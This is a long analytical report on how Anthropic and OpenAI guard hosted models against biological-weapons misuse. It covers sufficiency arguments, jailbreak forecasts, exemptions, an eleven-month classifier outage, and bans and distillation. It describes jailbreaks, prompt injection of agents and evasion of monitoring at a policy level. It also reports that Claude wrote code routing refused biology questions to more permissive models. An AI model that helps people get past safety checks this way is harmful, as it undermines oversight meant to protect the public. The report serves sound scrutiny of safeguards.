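OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability. To judge whether the release would advance what people could already do with open-weight models, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but on most tests at least one of the other models came close. The researchers did not give the other models the same extra training, so they probably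 underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

These conclusions fit poorly with OpenAI's decision on GPT-5. SecureBio had found that gpt-5-thinking was also about level with o3. By SecureBio's tests, OpenAI therefore released two models of similar biological ability in one week, one under heightened safeguards and the other, once altered by experts, with none. OpenAI could reply that it classed GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for stronger updates, and that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on its internal tests. Both points are fair, but they imply either that GPT-5 did not yet need its safeguards or that gpt-oss fell only narrowly below the threshold.

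The comparison with existing open-weight models is also a risky basis for release, because many small gains can add up to a large one. OpenAI had accepted this less than three weeks earlier, when it classed ChatGPT agent as High partly because a series of small gains might together be enough. For gpt-oss, it treated the small gain as reassuring. A mistake with gpt-oss would be harder to correct, because OpenAI can restrict a hosted model later but cannot recall downloaded weights.

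### What guarding a hosted model is worth

An attacker who cannot use one model can try another. Let H be the help an attacker would get from a hosted model without safeguards, J the help from a jailbroken version of it, and A the help from the best alternative that is easy to misuse. The safeguards then deny the attacker

H − max(J, A)

Better classifiers reduce the help an attacker can get from the guarded model. Once the alternatives offer more help than that, improving the classifiers further doesn't hinder the attacker. The value of the safeguards then depends on how much more capable the guarded model is than the alternatives.

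In August 2025, hosted models were not far ahead of open-weight ones by the available measurements. OpenAI had released o3 in April, and by August the open-weight model gpt-oss could match it on SecureBio's tests after expensive additional training by OpenAI. DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing was only about 3 to 5 points behind the altered gpt-oss. This suggests a lag of months rather than years, but few attackers could repeat OpenAI's training, and similar scores on written questions do not guarantee equal help with a long project. The comparison also cannot show the size of the gap in late 2026, because both hosted and open-weight models have improved since then.

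The built-in protections of some alternative models do little. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including CBRN weapons. An attacker can therefore get nearly all the help such a model is able to give. Poorly protected hosted models offer attackers the same opportunity, so the weakness of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's comparison also reduces the value of the stronger safeguards on Claude and GPT. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that tracks companies' safety measures, told NBC News that an equally powerful model without such guardrails would "inevitably" appear, and argued for an independent regulator.

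The formula leaves out some benefits of putting safeguards on hosted models. Companies can notice people who try to misuse their hosted products, but not people who run a model privately. A hosted product with built-in search and other tools is also easier for a novice to use than downloaded weights. And if the newest hosted models can give more dangerous help than any open-weight model, safeguards withhold that help until open-weight models catch up. Even a delay of a few months matters if the extra ability is large, but its length depends on developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

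## The companies' sufficiency arguments and their critics

Testers had found ways past both companies' safeguards before launch, but each company argued that its protection was still sufficient under its own policy. Critics have questioned both arguments and the policies behind them.

### Anthropic's argument

The RSP required safeguards that would make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" Claude Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledged that this phrase could reasonably be read in more than one way. It set no numerical target, because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons from which to calculate one. It decided that it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use a weapon, then put significant obstacles in the way.

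Anthropic rejected the stricter reading that it must block every path to harm, pointing out that the RSP also requires it to watch for successful attacks and fix the weaknesses quickly, which would be unnecessary if defences had to be perfect. This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but it does not establish how large an obstacle must be to count as significant. One of the policy's seven criteria is more demanding, requiring red teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic made a more modest claim, that universal jailbreaks had become "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain.

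The rest of the argument depends on the assumptions that the attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and is trying to make a kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Anthropic considered seven ways such an attacker might get lasting help.

| Source of help | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | It is hard to discover, few people have a reason to look for it, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix it quickly |
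| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, red teamers and people who publish jailbreaks |
| A secret universal jailbreak from someone else, for example on the black market | The few buyers would have to include the attacker, none could reveal it to Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
| An exemption, obtained by deception or through a stolen access key | Anthropic vets and monitors exempt users, sets security requirements for them and watches for leaked keys |
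| Weights that the attacker steals | Theft would be very challenging for the vast majority of attackers |
| Weights that someone else steals and makes widely available | The thief would also have to distribute the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
| Harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to serious help | The classifiers are designed to block such attempts |

Anthropic gave its fullest case for the first row. It expected to adjust the classifiers within one to ten days in many cases, though an attack that exposed a basic flaw might take weeks or months to fix. It forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in five to ten. Such interruptions would slow an attacker but not necessarily stop the project. Someone who needed help on 30 separate days, with a jailbreak available one day in ten, would finish in about 300 days.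 That delay is a significant obstacle in Anthropic's sense, particularly since the attacker would also have to keep learning new jailbreaks and avoid losing the account.

The argument that a jailbreak won't stay secret assumes that other people will soon find the same one. This is plausible if the system has only a few weaknesses, but the repeated successes of government testers suggest it has many, in which case an attacker could hold a jailbreak that nobody else ever finds. Anthropic might still detect it through offline monitoring, but the company published no figures on how often that monitoring catches a successful attack.

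The argument about harmless-looking questions has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic cited only what the classifiers were meant to do. The classifiers blocked everything in an internal attack-planning trial, but the participants were using an unguarded model and would have had little reason to disguise their questions.

Anthropic also judged the routes one at a time, but calling each one unlikely does not establish that the total risk is small. If each of the last six gave an attacker an independent 2% chance, for example, the chance that at least one worked would be about 11%. The 2% is illustrative, and Anthropic said it could not put confident numbers on these risks.

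The company promised to reassess the argument at least once a year. If it learned of a change that seriously weakened the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the RSP, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company listed possible responses, such as stronger classifiers and larger bounties, but described them as examples, not commitments.

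### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI based its case for ChatGPT agent on three claims. The first, robustness, was that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model while the safeguards are running. The second, enforcement, was that if harmful help got through, OpenAI would detect the misuse and respond before it led to severe harm. The third, access control, was that security measures further reduced the risk that someone would steal a helpful-only version of the model.

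The first claim is stronger than the evidence for it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to find and fix any that became public. A dedicated team would take reports from social media, the bounty programme and the product's traffic, reproduce each attack, patch the system and decide whether to retrain the model. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not estimate how long repairs would take or how often a working jailbreak would be available.

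Enforcement therefore matters most when a jailbreak works, and critics doubted that bans would stop a determined person who could open several accounts. OpenAI's threat model already included misuse through multiple accounts and the takeover of other people's accounts. The company said it had measures to keep banned users from returning but published no results for them. Its only published test of enforcement covered two days of heavy attacks by red teamers. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor also removes one of the signals that could lead to a ban, so the second claim partly depends on the first.

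Another criticism is that the published tests covered an earlier version of the system than the one OpenAI launched. OpenAI patched the weaknesses testers found, which improved the product but left outsiders without a measure of how hard the final version was to break. OpenAI could fairly reply that fixing weaknesses was the purpose of the tests. It could have answered the criticism by having testers attack the finished system and publishing how many hours they spent.

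OpenAI listed the risks that remained and explained why it accepted each one. One was that its policy might let some dangerous content through, because experts disagree about where to draw the line on research with both good and harmful uses. OpenAI thought the policy was cautious enough that it was more likely to block harmless questions than to allow dangerous ones. It also judged the risk from its planned trusted-access programme to be minimal because of strict conditions and vetting, but it had not yet launched the programme.

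The claims about access control have the least publicly available evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls as well as misuse safeguards for a High-capability model. The short security section of OpenAI's system card does not state that the controls meet the framework's High standard, and it reports no audit. Anthropic, by comparison, said it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard and brought in outside auditors.

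OpenAI had good reasons to keep the section on security short. Publishing the details of a security system would help thieves, and a novice is more likely to get help from a copied jailbreak than from a stolen model. But those reasons don't explain why OpenAI didn't say whether it met its own standard or whether an outsider had checked.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published a much more favourable assessment. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger, for its detailed system card and for its use of outside testers. She thought an attack taking weeks or months would give OpenAI a realistic chance to detect it and intervene.

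However, Teran raised but did not answer the questions of how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it would catch people who misused the model. These questions cover most of what the robustness and enforcement claims assert. Her assessment is best read as an endorsement of OpenAI's approach and openness, which is compatible with the critics' view that the company had not shown how well the safeguards worked.

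### Anthropic's changes before the launch

Anthropic amended its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's policy page called this a minor revision to a footnote.

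Critics thought the exclusion might be a large change. Anthropic did not say how many employees it covered, and many people at a company that builds models might need such access. Criminal hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to protect against them while excluding insiders. The timing also raised suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. Even some commentators who praised the early use of ASL-3 objected to a change so close to the launch. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had failed to meet the earlier standard, but outsiders had no way to check.

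Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. It argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to mass access, and that the relatively few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk.

This reasoning works for an employee who steals the model for personal use. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one theft could then give many people an unguarded model that Anthropic could not patch. Anthropic had listed this threat and dismissed it partly because theft would be difficult, although it would be easiest for insiders with access. However, the amendment changed Anthropic's commitments and may not have changed its practices. The company's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights also hinders a dishonest employee.

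Critics also asked whether the RSP's promise of protection against corporate espionage covered theft by executives at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. Some of these companies compete with Anthropic. Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment, but that this threat was outside the policy's scope because people with such access to the models counted as insiders. Many readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, so the promise was narrower than it appeared.

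The other charge is that Anthropic released Opus 4 without keeping a promise from 2023. Its first RSP said that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, made the charge on the day the model came out. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The article responded that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4.

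Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into numbered levels, and that it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It announced the new commitment on its policy page without mentioning that it had dropped the old one, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked there showed the change.

The broken promise made little difference to the safety of Opus 4, because Anthropic had tested the model and could rule out that it had reached the next biological threshold. The breach matters more for judging later commitments. The promise was meant to make Anthropic decide on the next set of protections before it needed them, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

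### Companies as judges of their own safeguards

The structural objection behind these disputes is that each company wrote its own standard, interpreted it, judged its own compliance and chose which evidence to publish. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its finding on an internal safeguards report, which the system card only summarizes. Anthropic's report is a redacted version of a longer one. Two of the RSP's seven criteria, those on threat modelling and partners' systems, rest on documents that outsiders cannot read. The threat-modelling criterion is especially important because the whole argument assumes that an attacker needs prolonged help.

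The Obsolete article pointed out that Anthropic would face no penalty for breaking the RSP beyond damage to its reputation. A company spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. This requirement makes a careless change less likely, but the board can still approve a weaker standard shortly before a launch, as it did in May 2025.

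The companies have a reasonable defence. Publishing some of the evidence would help attackers, and both companies let outside testers examine their systems. They also chose the more burdensome classification when the evidence was uncertain. A precautionary policy should apply safeguards early and remove them later if they prove unnecessary, and a company ridiculed for this will be slower to act next time. The companies published their sufficiency arguments, and critics could not have found the gaps in them otherwise.

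An independent reviewer, rather than the company, could make the final judgment. The reviewer could read the full evidence, keep the dangerous parts secret and publish a verdict on the rest.

### Version 3 of the RSP

The rewritten RSP of February 2026 moved partway toward such a system. Anthropic called its 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report" and said it had been useful enough to make such reports a regular practice. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under the policy, each report must assess the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the model's benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose where it has redacted the report and describe any notable departures from the safeguards it had said were in place.

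At the same time, Anthropic reduced what it promises to achieve on its own. For known biological and chemical weapons, its policy recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's 2025 reading, because it concerns the resulting danger, not just the obstacles to misuse. However, it is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but says it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting.

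Anthropic's firmer commitment is to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers and to maintain bounties, access controls and security measures. This prevents Anthropic from quietly removing the protections but doesn't ensure that they remain adequate, since equally robust classifiers might not protect a much more capable model as well.

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said its biological tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was low or to persuade others that it was high. In the new policy, Anthropic accepts that uncertain evidence can be enough to justify safeguards at one company but not to prompt action across the industry.

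The policy provides for little outside review of biological risk. Anthropic must get a review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines by the model's ability to automate AI research. Dangerous biological knowledge alone does not trigger the requirement. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has run voluntary pilots. Anthropic also commissions a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

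### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

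Access of this kind could reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But Anthropic's experience fits the argument. Its classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms for months, and someone able to inspect the company's systems might have found the gap.

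Not everyone accepts that these evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued before the October announcement that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR from this role. The later agreement on publishing addresses part of the criticism by allowing METR to make an unfavourable finding public, but METR still cannot make Anthropic act on it.

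The other evaluators may matter more for the biological safeguards. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has the relevant expertise but advised both companies on their threat models, so it would need to question assumptions it had helped develop. The consultancy Accenture will also test safeguards as part of its work with Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

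### Legal duties

Governments have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic and OpenAI were already writing. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act as rules that require leading developers to create and publish such frameworks. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

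A duty to publish a framework does not by itself set how hard a biological jailbreak must be to find or how quickly a company must fix one. Anthropic also handles its legal obligations in separate documents and still calls the RSP voluntary. The company can therefore revise any promise that appears only in the RSP, such as the minimum standard for its classifiers.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Unlike METR or AISI, the Commission can examine a model without the developer's agreement and penalize breaches.

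## The operating record from 2025 to 2026

Public release exposed the safeguards to people whom neither company had recruited to test them. Their use of the models could also test a forecast Anthropic had made in May 2025. Anthropic has since published two risk reports and an account of biological misuse on its platform. OpenAI has published much less.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic had expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten, or 27 to 54 days over nine months. In February 2026, about nine months after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak.

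Anthropic counted a jailbreak as public only if someone could readily find it by searching the internet for terms such as "jailbreak", so one that circulated in a closed chat group did not count. The firms that Anthropic hired to search private forums and black markets found no universal jailbreaks there either, though Anthropic acknowledged that the firms might have failed to get into the right places.

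The result also depended on what people did with the jailbreaks they found. FAR.AI reported its general method for beating the biological filters to Anthropic and did not post it online. Bounty hunters and outside red teamers found other jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model less capable, though Anthropic had tested this only to a limited extent. If any of these people had published a highly effective universal jailbreak, the count would not have been zero. The record is good evidence that a novice searching the web in 2025 would not have found a working jailbreak, but weaker evidence that few people could have supplied one.

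### Slow repairs

By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, which it was still working on. It admitted that the private ones "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long they took, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed its original estimate of one to ten days by a little or by months.

Retraining was probably not the main cause of the delay. In its 2025 test, Anthropic had built a new classifier in under an hour and estimated that evaluation would take another hour or two, although deployment could take days. The February report suggests other reasons. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers. It also considers how much work a repair needs, how the repair would affect legitimate users, and whether the jailbreak is widely known. The company would therefore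 probably repair a public jailbreak faster than it repaired these.

Repair times matter to the forecast because they determine how long each public jailbreak remains usable:

days exposed per year ≈ public jailbreaks per year × days to repair each one

Seven public jailbreaks a year would fit within the 73-day limit if each took ten days to repair, but two would exceed it if each took six weeks. Anthropic stayed within its forecast because nobody published a universal jailbreak. Its slow repairs therefore had no effect on the score, though they would matter as soon as someone published one.

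In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that what stood out most about the classifiers was that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic aims for its own red teamers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined, and Mowshowitz described its progress on the set of goals that includes this one as marginal. If one government team finds weaknesses that the company's own staff and a large bounty programme miss, other skilled outsiders may too.

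### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute. The forecast has the same problem, because Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are effective enough to count.

A draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks followed the dispute. A common scale could help because the four factors that Anthropic listed in February for choosing a response combine the danger of a jailbreak (how widely known it is and how well it works) with the burden of repairing it (the resources required and the effect on users). When a repair is slow, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor or found it burdensome to fix. A separate severity rating would let them tell, provided that someone other than the affected company could check it.

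### Offline monitoring

In February Anthropic reported that it had "de-emphasized" its monitoring of stored conversations because it had not found the results actionable enough to prioritize the work.

By cutting back its searches of stored conversations, Anthropic weakened its defence against attackers who find a jailbreak and keep it secret. Such a jailbreak gets past the real-time guards, and its owner has no reason to claim a bounty or post it where Anthropic's contractors might look. The searches were the most direct way to catch it. They were also the best way to test Anthropic's view, which it still held, that secret jailbreaks were unlikely to help an attacker.

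By August 2026, Anthropic was moving toward storing data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's report. A long weapons project could consist of requests that each look harmless, and only a record of all of them would reveal the pattern. Anthropic had already caught several people using stolen accounts or keys to attack the accounts' owners, but only by looking across many requests. Some customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and the post predicted that some in highly regulated industries would leave.

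### Exemptions in practice

Some people use Claude without the real-time guards because their work requires it. In its February report, Anthropic disclosed that one major life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also offers Claude Gov, a version that does not require the guards and runs on isolated US government networks for secret and top-secret work. It was willing to provide Claude Gov to as many authorised users as it could serve. Millions of people hold the necessary security clearances, but users also need access to the networks.

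At first, an exemption could cover a whole organisation. On 19 November 2025 Anthropic began granting exemptions within large organisations only to employees who could show they needed one, though it still reviewed security for the whole organisation. That month it also began to consider whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk. The change to individual exemptions reduced the number of accounts worth stealing, but it came six months after the launch.

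Anthropic also became a little less confident that exemptions would not be misused. In 2025 it had called such misuse unlikely. In February 2026 it called it "unlikely, though not implausible" and said it would need to keep improving its vetting because it expected to grant more exemptions.

The August report describes another way to misuse an exemption. An attacker could hide instructions in material that an exempt user's AI agent reads, and so make the agent work on a weapon. Anthropic thought this extremely unlikely to give meaningful help. Part of its reasoning, as rud.is explains, was that anyone who could reliably take over agents this way could already profit by using them for ordinary work without paying, and no significant operation of this kind has come to light. This is a reasonable argument that large-scale hijacking is unlikely, but it is weaker for an attacker who targets a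 single laboratory and needs only a few dozen answers.

### Eleven months without classifiers

A mistake let many more people use the models without biological safeguards. Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply contractors who talk to its models and judge their answers, and it uses this feedback in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reported in August that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

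| Users without real-time biological guards | Number | Who vetted them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of one life-sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Users of Claude Gov | No fixed limit | US government |
| Other exempt users | A few hundred | Anthropic |
| Feedback contractors, by mistake | About 50,000 | Outside vendors |

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of harmful conversations, so reviewers who looked for classifier alerts from these platforms would have found none, whatever the contractors had asked.

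Many vendors also had no screening that could have stopped even someone who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have provided the access. The attacker would have needed no jailbreaking skill, but would have had to know or guess that the safeguards were off.

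Anthropic had a system that should have caught this kind of gap. Its February report, published while the gap was still open, describes regular tests that sent identical prompts to the company's own service and to those of its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, to check that all of them blocked the same content. But the tests did not cover Anthropic's feedback platforms, because the company had not considered that misuse could occur there.

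The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic found the gap, but it describes an outside tip in April 2026 about another security failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Both problems ended in the same month, so the investigation may have led Anthropic to the missing classifiers, but this is a guess.

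### What the review could show

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written to the models on the feedback platforms during the eleven months. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red teaming by contractors. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

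The review was a sensible response and makes widespread misuse unlikely. Its weakest part is the sample of red-teaming conversations. Anthropic itself had recognized that an attacker could have taken a job as a red-teaming contractor, where asking dangerous questions is part of the work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations in that group. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. The true number is probably much lower, because few people want to make a biological weapon. Anthropic could have reduced the uncertainty by having staff read the other 348.

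The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous requests, so it could have missed a project split into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic later cited this kind of misuse as a reason for keeping data longer.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its view that a novice would need help over weeks or months. But a person can get prolonged help through many short conversations, and the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each. That average shows that many of them had enough access for a long project, though not what any one of them asked.

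### How the gap changed the risk rating

In an assessment published in February, Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In its August report, it corrected that assessment and judged that the risk in February had been low. The labels have no numbers attached, so the size of the change is unclear.

The gap also affects how to judge Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report states in a footnote that if the output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, the company would treat the outage as similar to, but worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected such events to be rare. Under that rule, eleven months without classifiers would far exceed the 73-day limit if the platforms had been open to everyone. However, they were open to about 50,000 people, and the forecast concerned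 jailbreaks that anyone could find. The fairest assessment is that Anthropic met its forecast for the general public, but its classifiers did not cover a large group of contractors.

After finding this gap, Anthropic thought it more likely that its systems had similar problems it did not know about, The Next Web reported. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right worry. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them rather than found a way through them. The same had happened at OpenAI in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute found configuration faults that let harmful material avoid moderation entirely.

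No outsider has checked the August report on behalf of Anthropic's governing bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next report.

Anthropic's August report also includes a revised threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons, while the new one covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its models might already give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Readers comparing Anthropic's findings across reports therefore need to check which threshold each report uses.

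### Bans and returning users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of biological misuse on a hosted model. It describes five cases that the company found in 2026, all involving working scientists outside the regions where Anthropic offers its service. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was concerned because their research could also have helped a weapons programme, and some of it had links to state or military institutions.

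One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project would have altered a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators found that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the network that disguised the users' location, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

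The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through other companies' services. The platform now sent biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Claude had written much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also continued to help edit the group's research documents.

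The classifier worked as intended in this case, blocking every request connected with the original application. The ban was much less effective, as critics of OpenAI's reliance on bans had feared. The operator belonged to an organised group with technical skill that a novice working alone may not have. But the case shows that a determined user can return very quickly after a ban, and can use other companies' models for requests that a guarded model refuses.

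In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic runs under its weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic estimated that these models provided limited help, mostly with analysing data, designing the study and developing ideas.

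Anthropic presented this as a success because its safeguards had pushed the researcher to weaker models. It is also the clearest real example of the gap Anthropic left by putting the new classifiers only on its stronger models. In Anthropic's planning trial, Sonnet 4 had provided nearly half as much help to novices as Opus 4, though an experienced scientist might gain less from Sonnet 4 than a novice would.

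The classifiers did not stop the other three projects, which concerned toxins and a family of viruses that includes smallpox. In one, a customer who had bought access through a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic said it had designed its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and that such research could equally lead to medicines. It concluded that classifiers alone could not distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones, and that the safest way to offer advanced biology was through programmes for vetted users.

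Anthropic banned the accounts used for the two toxin projects because their users had evaded its regional restrictions, so it could act without deciding whether the biology was dangerous. It will have to make that decision when similar work comes from a country it serves.

The five cases are a selection, and Anthropic did not publish the total number of people it had banned for biological misuse. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, but these figures do not separate biological misuse from spam, fraud or other violations.

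### Copying abilities without a jailbreak

Anthropic also described attempts to copy Claude's abilities into models without its safeguards through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It reported detecting unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. It attributed the largest operation to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. On the busiest days, nearly 3 million exchanges came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and is the only source for the figures.

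Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology. A classifier guard cannot prevent this, since it is meant to let harmless conversations through. Anthropic's 2025 list of ways an attacker might get lasting help did not include distillation. The February list had an additional entry, which Anthropic redacted.

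Anthropic has tried to make copied conversations less useful by shortening the reasoning that users can see. When it tested these defences by training models on the altered text, the models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, according to rud.is. By mid-July the full set of defences applied only to Claude Fable 5, and the company described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

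If a copied model helps an attacker more than the alternatives they already have, the safeguards on the original model protect less, even if nobody ever jailbreaks the original. How much biological ability these companies gained from Claude is unknown.

### OpenAI's thinner record

OpenAI made no comparable forecast. It does not appear to have published repair times from ordinary use, the number of people it has banned for biological misuse, or figures on trusted access like Anthropic's for its exemptions.

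In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its own safeguards. A month later, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes. That figure suggests some demand, but it does not show how many of these people got a useful answer or planned to use it.

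Anthropic looks careless in places because it searched for its own failures and published them. It said it disclosed them partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. OpenAI's shorter record is not evidence that its safeguards worked worse. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI checked and found nothing, found something and fixed it quietly, or never looked.

### Why the absence of known misuse is weak evidence

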